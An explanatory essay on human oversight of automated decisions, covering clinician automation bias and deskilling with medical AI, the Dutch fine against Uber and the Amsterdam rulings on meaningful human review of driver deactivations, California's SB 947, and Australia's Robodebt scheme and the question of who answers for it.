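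*Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with AI and once without. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI, meaning that the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. This high figure is easy to misread, because the clinicians made only 290 errors in 8,000 readings with AI. The AI misled them 132 times but corrected them 833 times, and their accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. They were also more accurate with AI than the AI was alone, at about 91 percent.

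Most of the improvement was among clinicians with less experience of this injury. Orthopaedic doctors without training in sports medicine improved from 79.0 to 95.5 percent, while specialists improved only from 96.5 to 98.2 percent. The software displayed its confidence with each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned participants not to rely on it when confidence was low. This may explain why participants resisted about three-quarters of the wrong answers that could have misled them. In interviews afterwards, none of the clinicians thought the AI had misled them.

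The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them from it. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

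### What the pooled experiments show

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 to see when people and AI do better together. They measured the results in standard deviations, so that if scores in an experiment typically vary by 10 points, an effect of 0.2 means 2 points. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives their main figures:

| Comparison | Average effect |
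|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but a person working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while weaker ones override good advice. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the losses came in decision tasks, while creative tasks such as writing showed gains. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

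The same team now runs a self-updating version that includes generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, so newer AI has not removed the loss. The results vary widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements go into the second figure, because few researchers also tested the AI alone. The second comparison also sets a hard standard, since a hospital choosing a system doesn't know in advance whether its doctors or the software will do better.

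Doctors who use an AI model can do much worse than the model alone. In a trial of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult the model scored 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the other doctors and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone. The researchers suggested that doctors had asked the model poor questions or dismissed answers that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

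*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results. People working with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did better than GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The paper attributes this to users who actively questioned the model and checked its answers. Llama-3.1-8B performed much worse than GPT-4o when each was tested alone, but it helped people almost as much. A hospital therefore can't choose the best assistant for its doctors from the models' solo test scores.

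### Doctors and models as a group

A formula can also combine doctors' diagnoses with an AI's, without the doctors seeing the AI's answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, took 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had made of 2,133 written cases and gave the same cases to five language models. Doctors and models each ranked the possible diagnoses. The formula gave a diagnosis one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third of a point for each third and so on, and gave more weight to more accurate sources.

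Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second. One model lists the clot and then heart failure, and another lists heart failure and then the clot. With equal weights, the clot gets 2 points, heart failure 1.5 and pneumonia 1. The clot becomes the group's first diagnosis, although only one of the three lists had it first.

The five models together beat 85 percent of the doctors, but adding even one doctor improved the result because the doctors' mistakes differed from the models'. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30 to 38 percent of the time, usually in first place. In the experiment with machine-learning engineers, averaging men's and women's predictions helped for the same reason.

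This method avoids automation bias because doctors diagnose every case without first seeing the AI's answer, but for the same reason it saves no work. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are well behind those of late 2026, so the benefit of adding a doctor may have shrunk, and the test needs repeating.

### Loss of skill

All these arrangements assume that doctors remain as good as they were before the software arrived. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence that they may not. They studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI that marks adenomas on the screen, the growths doctors look for because they can turn into cancer.

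The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

Sánchez, who describes the study, treats it as an early warning. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random. The later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the centres between the two periods. The rate remained lower after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. A trial could settle much of this by introducing the AI at randomly chosen centres and testing all the doctors without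 it.

Even if the loss of skill is real, using AI may still be better for patients. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients when they used AI and 40.4 percent when they didn't. The loss of skill would matter when the system fails, when a doctor moves to a hospital without one, or when the hospital relies on the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes.

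MASAI provides limited evidence that working with AI did not weaken radiologists' unaided reading. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide whether they would read with AI or without it. If their unaided reading had weakened, the detection rate in the double-reading group would have fallen, making the AI look better than it was. But that group's rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the programme's rate before the trial. The radiologists also stayed in practice because they read without AI in about half of their sessions. Radiologists at a hospital that uses AI for every scan lose that practice unless the hospital schedules some sessions without it.

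### Dividing cases or sharing them

A hospital can divide cases between doctors and software, or it can show doctors the software's answer on every case. The evidence favours dividing cases where the software's output shows which of its answers are reliable, as it largely did in the MASAI trial. Showing doctors the software's answer is better where they can easily check it or have information the software lacks.

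Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis when it is more likely to mislead than to correct. They estimate from existing answers, not a new test, that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7 percent. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores the same approach for patient groups whose predictions are less accurate. Another option is to hide the AI's opinion until the doctors have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a joint meeting even if neither had flagged it. This protects the doctors' independence but doesn't reduce the number of readings they do. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports Swedish findings from 2023 that AI and one radiologist,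 reading independently, did as well as two radiologists, which would halve the number of readings radiologists do.

The best division of work changes as the software improves. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans. The software classifies 700 of them with high confidence, and nearly all of those results are correct. It gets 75 percent of the other 300 right, while doctors get 85 percent, so sending those 300 to doctors produces 30 more correct answers. If a new version gets 84 percent of them right, sending them to doctors adds only 3 correct answers. If the next version gets 88 percent right, sending them to doctors results in 9 fewer correct answers. By then, the hospital should send doctors only the cases where they have information the software lacks, such as a lump the patient has noticed or an earlier operation. The better judges in the bail study probably also beat the software by using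 facts it did not have.

Better software also makes the remaining human checks harder to do well. The American health agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI system rarely makes mistakes. A radiologist who reads 5,000 low-scoring scans to find one cancer already faces this risk, and with a more accurate system she would have to read even more scans for each cancer she found.

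If software clears low-scoring scans alone, someone must still notice when it starts to fail. Spot checks would not be enough. If radiologists read a random 5 percent of 30,000 low-scoring scans, those 1,500 scans would contain about 0.3 detectable cancers at the MASAI rate. If the software began missing five times as many cancers, they would contain 1.5, which is still too few to reveal the problem. Interval cancers are a better signal, but they can take two years to appear.

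Lång and colleagues are storing the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the software on them. A screening programme could also store its mammograms and, before each update, check whether the new version still gives high scores to the women who turned out to have cancer. This would catch a bad update, but not a fault that appears only with images from a new mammography machine.

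## Uber's automated suspensions and what counts as a human decision

In the Swedish trial, a doctor read every scan, whatever score the software gave it. By contrast, the Dutch data protection authority says that software at the ride-hailing company Uber blocked drivers' accounts in Europe without anyone at the company looking at their cases first. The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, and Uber has appealed. In earlier lawsuits, Uber had argued that its employees did review such cases, so the courts had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

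### The complaint of 171 French drivers

Uber drivers get their work through an app, so they immediately lose their income from Uber if the company blocks their account, which it calls deactivation. The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained on their behalf to CNIL, the French data protection authority. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, while PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) gives 2019. PersonalData.IO is a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data from Uber. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

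The same complaint had already led to two smaller fines for Uber: €10 million in 2023 for not giving drivers enough information, and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. The third decision concerns deactivations between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

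Uber's (2023) presentation to officials in Minnesota shows how a rating rule can work, although the European rules may have differed. A driver's rating was the average of the last 500 ratings from passengers, and drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul had to stay at 4.5 or above. If a one-star rating replaces a five-star one, the average falls by 4/500, or 0.008, so a driver at 4.52 would drop below the minimum after three such replacements, even though no passenger decided that the driver should lose the work.

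The Dutch authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR because the deactivations were solely automated decisions that significantly affected drivers. CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found a breach of Article 13 because Uber should have told drivers more about how it made these decisions. Neither breach depends on whether a particular driver had cheated, so Uber could have received the same fine even if its fraud detection had been perfectly accurate.

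### Uber's answer

Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denies ever automating permanent deactivations for low ratings, which contradicts the authority. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports a weaker claim from Uber, that it no longer automates these deactivations. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Uber as saying that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

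Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended temporarily. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, therefore overstates the amount per affected driver. The authority has not published its own count, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026). The legal maximum depends on a company's turnover, not on how many people it wronged. At 4 percent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion, the maximum would have been roughly €1.78 billion, so the fine was a little under half of what the law allowed.

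The point about brief suspensions is stronger. If a driver is cheating passengers, waiting for a reviewer could let the cheating continue all night. But an honest driver whose account the software blocks at six o'clock loses the evening's earnings even if a reviewer restores it at midnight. A company that needs to act within seconds could keep reviewers on duty and compensate the drivers they clear for lost hours.

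On 8 October 2026, the European Data Protection Board reported that Uber had appealed and that the courts had not made a final decision. Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

### One review procedure, two judgments

Another group of drivers had already taken Uber to court in Amsterdam. They worked in Britain, apart from one in Portugal, and had the support of a drivers' union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. They also sued Ola, an Indian competitor.

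In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on a claim by four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only raised the first suspicion, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its employees had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this explanation, found "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

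The drivers suing Ola did better. The court treated the company's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. Ola had to disclose the main criteria behind such decisions and the role each one played (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

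A month later, in a short decision on other British drivers, the Amsterdam court held that Uber's dismissals were solely automated. It gave Uber a week to restore the drivers' accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

The four drivers who had lost in March 2021 appealed, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on human review. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber again described its procedure, in which software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two employees then decided by following internal protocols. The employees worked in Kraków, Poland. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown their work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber*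 (2023). Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no example of the team talking to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

The two courts considered much the same procedure, but the first relied on Uber's description of it, while the second wanted evidence of what the employees did. The appeal judgment therefore establishes only that Uber couldn't show that the reviewers in Kraków were careful, not that they were careless. It was reasonable to expect Uber to provide this evidence, because drivers have no access to the records of an office in another country.

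Requiring two people to agree on a suspension protects drivers more when the reviewers work independently. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 drivers, and each reviewer can spot 30 percent of wrong flags. If they work independently, the first clears 30 drivers and the second clears 21 of the other 70, so 51 keep their accounts. If the second reviewer just agrees with the first, only 30 keep their accounts. If a driver took a detour because the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy, both reviewers may miss this unless they ask.

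The finding gave the drivers a right to information. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors in their automated decisions and the general weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for them. The companies could protect some trade secrets but could not use them to withhold everything. The rulings also covered how the software matched drivers with passengers and set fares. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 the district court imposed penalties of €584,000, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

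Metikoš regrets that the appeal court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A driver has just as much reason to want one when an employee makes the final decision but relies heavily on a fraud score. Under the court's reading, the drivers could get an explanation only because Uber had failed to prove that its human review was real.

### The test of meaningful involvement

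Under European data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, last revised in February 2018, a person's involvement in a decision must be more than symbolic. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatic profiles without any real influence on the result.

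An employee's authority to overrule the software depends partly on the job description. An employee may formally be able to clear a driver, but only with a supervisor's signature, while confirming the software's suspicion requires no signature. If managers also count every cleared driver who later cheats, but never count the honest drivers the employee deactivated, most employees will soon learn to confirm the suspicion. Bail judges face a similar pressure, since the public sees only the mistakes they make by releasing someone.

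To judge a detour competently, a reviewer needs to know how often GPS is wrong among tall buildings and which driving patterns are suspicious in a particular city. An experienced driver might be more useful than a lawyer who doesn't know these things. The appeal court didn't specify what qualifications reviewers need, but a company that can't say what its reviewers know will have trouble proving that they are competent.

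The software often lacks relevant facts. A map of the trip shows a detour but not the police officer who redirected traffic. The reviewer can learn about the officer only from the driver or the passenger, so in many fraud cases it is hard to see how a review could be meaningful without contacting at least one of them.

An employee who only checks that a driver's rating of 4.49 is below the 4.5 minimum has nothing to decide, even with full authority, ample competence and all the numbers. The review can change the outcome only if the employee can consider whether the ratings were fair (passengers may have marked the driver down for an accent) and whether the minimum should apply in this case.

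If reviewers confirm 98 percent of the software's flags, they may be confirming flags without reading the files, or the software may be right 98 percent of the time. The rate at which they overrule it therefore doesn't show whether they have a real influence. A company could find out by adding invented files of clearly innocent drivers to the review queue. If reviewers deactivate most of those drivers too, the review is symbolic.

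The test also does not specify at what stage the person must act. If a company's employees rely on a fraud score as heavily as lenders relied on SCHUFA's, the score may count as the automated decision, even though a person makes the final decision.

### Quasi-automation

In 2019 Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called it "quasi-automation" when people serve as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism in an otherwise completely automated decision-making system". SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes this definition and explains Wagner's worry that rules written for purely automated decisions don't apply once a person signs. The signature makes the decision legally a human one but changes almost nothing else about it.

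Having an employee confirm each decision also costs little. At €20 an hour and one case a minute, it adds about 33 cents per decision. If a court accepts that confirmation as human involvement, the company no longer needs to fit one of the exceptions in Article 22 or offer the safeguards that come with them. On the Amsterdam appeal court's reading, it does not have to explain the software's logic either. A rule that covers only solely automated decisions therefore gives companies a reason to hire people to approve decisions, but not to let them use their own judgement.

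The Uber judgments show both how this can happen and how a court can prevent it. In 2021 the court accepted a description of two employees as enough to take the deactivations outside Article 22. The appeal judges rejected that in 2023 because they treated a symbolic review as no review. Wagner's warning is therefore too pessimistic about what European law permits, but it may still describe what usually happens. Four drivers needed a union, a campaign group and an appeal to find out that Uber could not back up its account, and few people who lose work have that much help.

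Quasi-automation doesn't have to be deliberate. A company may start with careful reviewers and then let the number of flags grow faster than the staff. If four reviewers share 80 cases a day, they have about 24 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. At 1,600 cases, they have little more than a minute, although the written procedure hasn't changed.

### California's SB 947

A California law covers some decisions even when a person makes them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. SmarterArticles summarises its main provisions, drawing largely on law firms' analyses. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, personnel records, the person's work, peer reviews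 or interviews with witnesses. An employer may not use output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or considers inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law covers systems that use machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a simplified output, "including a score, classification, or recommendation". After the decision, the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on such a system and that a person corroborated the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data used. Employers may not use these systems to infer protected characteristics, and they may not retaliate against workers who use their rights under the law.

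The European guidelines and California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions focus on the reviewer's powers and knowledge. SB 947 focuses instead on the evidence, which makes quasi-automation harder because a signature alone does not satisfy the law and an investigating official can ask to see what the reviewer consulted.

However, the other evidence may come from the same system. Amazon's warehouses, for example, have tracked "time off task", the minutes when a worker's scanner is idle. Suppose the software recommends firing a worker after 50 idle minutes, and the reviewer finds two earlier warnings in her personnel file and a poor evaluation from her manager. If the software also generated the warnings, and the manager wrote the evaluation after seeing her idle time, neither independently supports the recommendation. A colleague, by contrast, might tell the reviewer that the conveyor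 belt had broken down. California could close this gap by requiring at least one piece of evidence that does not come from the system's measurements.

In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote to American labour officials that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it fired people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. SB 947 would require more than a power to override, which has no effect if nobody uses it.

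An earlier bill, SB 7, would also have required employers to tell workers in advance which automated systems would be used in decisions about them. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools. SB 947 requires notice only after a decision, and only to the people affected. A warehouse worker may therefore not learn that the company relied on her idle minutes until after it has fired her, when it is too late to get a faulty scanner replaced or ask a colleague to note that the belt has stopped.

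The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, summed up the bill's purpose as "That bosses should have souls." Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told *The Guardian* that the new laws "have teeth" but complained of "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool". Her complaint is partly fair for a small business that uses a simple scheduling program. It is weaker for the corroboration duty, which applies only when an employer wants to punish someone based mainly on a program's recommendation.

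The law's penalties appear weak. The maximum is $500 per violation, and only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a worker who loses a job cannot sue under it. Amazon said it fired about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018. If a California employer broke the law once in each of 300 such cases, it would owe at most $150,000, which may be less than the cost of investigating each case properly.

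Employers must also judge for themselves whether they relied "primarily" on the software. An employer that decides it didn't will not look for corroboration or send the notice, and the worker may never learn that a program recommended firing her.

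## Australia's Robodebt scheme and who answers for an automated decision

Under the Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from people it thought had under-reported their earnings. The government deliberately removed human reviewers because the planned savings depended on doing without them, whereas Uber claimed that two employees reviewed its fraud cases. The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement.

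### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns nothing for 13 fortnights and lives on benefits. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She reports all of this correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year, and the software divides this by 26 to get $1,000 a fortnight. It therefore treats her as having hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she spent on benefits. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100, the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total. With the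 10 percent penalty that the department added, her bill comes to $6,435, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have done no harm here if the employer had given the exact dates of her job, because the software would then have spread her pay over only the fortnights she worked. But employers only had to give the financial year, and many people on benefits have casual or irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about the method in 2017. He recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

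Robodebt did not use machine learning. A clerk could have done the division on paper, and IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that it was "not technically an AI system". The rule was as easy to understand as the interpretable models Cynthia Rudin advocates, but the debt notices did not explain it, so the people who got them couldn't see the mistake.

### The missing reviewer

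The former judge Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission into the scheme. A Royal Commission is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), before Robodebt a mismatch between tax and welfare records only prompted further checks. Each year, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services read about 20,000 of the most suspicious files and contacted the recipients. If that did not explain the mismatch, they required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

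Under Robodebt, the department sent people notices telling them to explain the difference online. If they did not reply or could not explain it, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. It did the same to people who logged on and truthfully confirmed their total pay for the year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts".

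The scheme shifted both the work and the burden of proof from the department to recipients. The department could still have demanded pay records from employers, but it left recipients to find payslips up to five years old, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

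Many people never replied, often because the department had written to an old address. In 2015 trials, only about 40 percent had made contact, so officials had reason to expect that the software would average most people's incomes by default. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme. This left recipients as the only people who could stop a wrong debt, and they often didn't know about it.

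### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. Human Services ran it, and Social Services was in charge of welfare policy and law. Both received warnings, as the Royal Commission's overview shows:

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might conflict with the law | The proposal to Cabinet in early 2015 left out averaging and stated that no new law was necessary |
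| December 2016 and January 2017 | Welfare groups and journalists reported clearly wrong debts and a suicide | Ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the method had not changed |
| Early 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal | Social Services first held back the 2014 advice, then explained it away |
| During the scheme | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases, did not appeal and carried on |
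| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice was that the law did not permit averaging | Officials never had the draft completed |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion | The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone two months later |

Some of these safeguards made matters worse. The Ombudsman accepted the departments' account and reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

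The tribunal reached the right answer, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not use them to challenge their own debts. If Human Services had appealed, a higher level of the tribunal might have settled the question years earlier. The department used a similar tactic in 2019, when a woman called Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. It recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

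### Settlements and findings

In November 2019, a second recipient, Amato, obtained a Federal Court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. Other recipients began a class action the same month. The government announced refunds in 2020. It settled the class action for about $112 million, on top of the refunds, on the day the trial was due to begin.

Murphy (2021) approved that settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* and wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But the judge saw little evidence that they "actually knew" the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

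The Royal Commission had much more evidence, including more than 958,000 documents and testimony from 115 witnesses. In July 2023 it reported dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It found that Scott Morrison, who approved the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, and that Alan Tudge, a later human services minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had done nothing of substance when she learned of information that pointed to illegality.

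Lawyers for the class action used the new evidence to reopen the settlement. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. In June 2026 Beach approved another $475 million in compensation and called Robodebt "a fiasco in public administration". The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a recipient's death, because many documented deaths were connected with the debts.

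The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. After $35 million goes to the company that financed the lawsuit, the settlement would average roughly $3,500 per claimant. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says payments should start before the end of 2026. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that contained the scheme to save $1.7 billion.

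Individuals have faced milder consequences. A public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, and attributed 12 of the breaches to Campbell, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its conclusions in March 2026. That commission cleared four of them, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct and found that the other two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told Social Services officials in 2015 that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman.

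Neither will be prosecuted on these findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that the case against both relied on what they had told the Commission's investigators, and that the law bars prosecutors from using those statements.

### Three accounts of responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally blame people for an outcome only if they knew enough about it and had enough control to prevent it. A machine that learns may act on rules that neither its maker nor its user wrote or could have predicted, and Matthias argued that it is then unfair to blame either of them.

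Robodebt had no gap of this kind. Officials chose the rule, their own lawyers had pointed out the problem before launch, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone as soon as it decided to. But the case is a poor test of Matthias's argument because the software did not learn.

Robodebt shows that an organisation can create a similar gap in responsibility without sophisticated technology. Ministers said they had relied on their departments and on the Ombudsman, who had also relied on the departments. In 2021 this made it hard to prove that any particular person knew the scheme was unlawful. The gap was in the evidence, and the Royal Commission closed much of it by obtaining the documents.

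The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would take the blame when an automated system fails. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed despite having had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Clyde (2021) similarly complains in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that people who review automated decisions get responsibility without power.

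Robodebt had few operators left to blame, and the inquiries concentrated on senior people. Investigators faulted Withnell and Wilson for deceiving others rather than for failing to control a machine, so they were not crumple zones in Elish's sense. If anyone took the blame first, it was the recipients, who were closest to the software and whom the penalty treated as having failed to report income. But Elish was writing about operators, and a scheme that kept its operators, such as the one behind the Dutch benefits scandal, would test the idea better.

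The third view is that the people who authorise a system must answer for it. This fits Robodebt best, because the important choices were made before the first notice was sent: to average incomes, to drop the officers' checks, and to go ahead without changing the law. An inquiry could trace each choice to particular people.

It is hard to say how much an authoriser has to find out. In February 2015 Morrison signed a briefing that mentioned Social Services' advice that the law would have to change. By early March, the proposal stated that no change was necessary. The Royal Commission thought he should have asked why. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt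 Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the NACC report clears him of misleading Cabinet.

Relying honestly on bad advice is a good defence against a charge of corruption, but a weaker one for a minister who approved debt claims against hundreds of thousands of people without asking how a known legal problem had disappeared in a few weeks. Under British law, officials are similarly expected to make reasonable inquiries before they decide.

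Robodebt is an easy case for this view because the method was unlawful and the advice was in writing. Suppose instead that officials lawfully approve a machine-learning model, test it honestly, and later discover that its decisions are unfair to a group nobody had thought to check. They should still have to explain the failure and repair the harm, but it is much less clear that they deserve blame.

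### A legal basis and a responsible official

Robodebt officials should have been required to show someone else their legal basis. One proposal is a general rule that every automated decision must have a clear legal basis, but this would have added nothing to their obligations, because the law already required them to use people's actual fortnightly income.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any new budget proposal state whether it requires a change in the law, include the legal advice, and state whether the government's own law office agrees with that advice. This would make it much harder to repeat what happened in 2015, when the proposal no longer mentioned the legal problem by the time it reached Cabinet. Departments have since adopted the recommendations on the budget process, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford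 executive summary*.

Parliament could have legalised averaging, and the woman's $6,435 debt would then have been lawful but just as unfair. But the government would have had to defend the change in public, and the Royal Commission thought that legislation to rewrite people's past entitlements would certainly have met opposition.

The Royal Commission also wanted a single legal framework for automated government decisions. Departments would tell people in plain language that they use automation, give them a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules. Under such a framework, Whiteford could have objected to the averaging before the first notice went out. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but on this one promised only to consider legislation. The Attorney-General's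 Department consulted on a framework in late 2024. In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (March 2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation.

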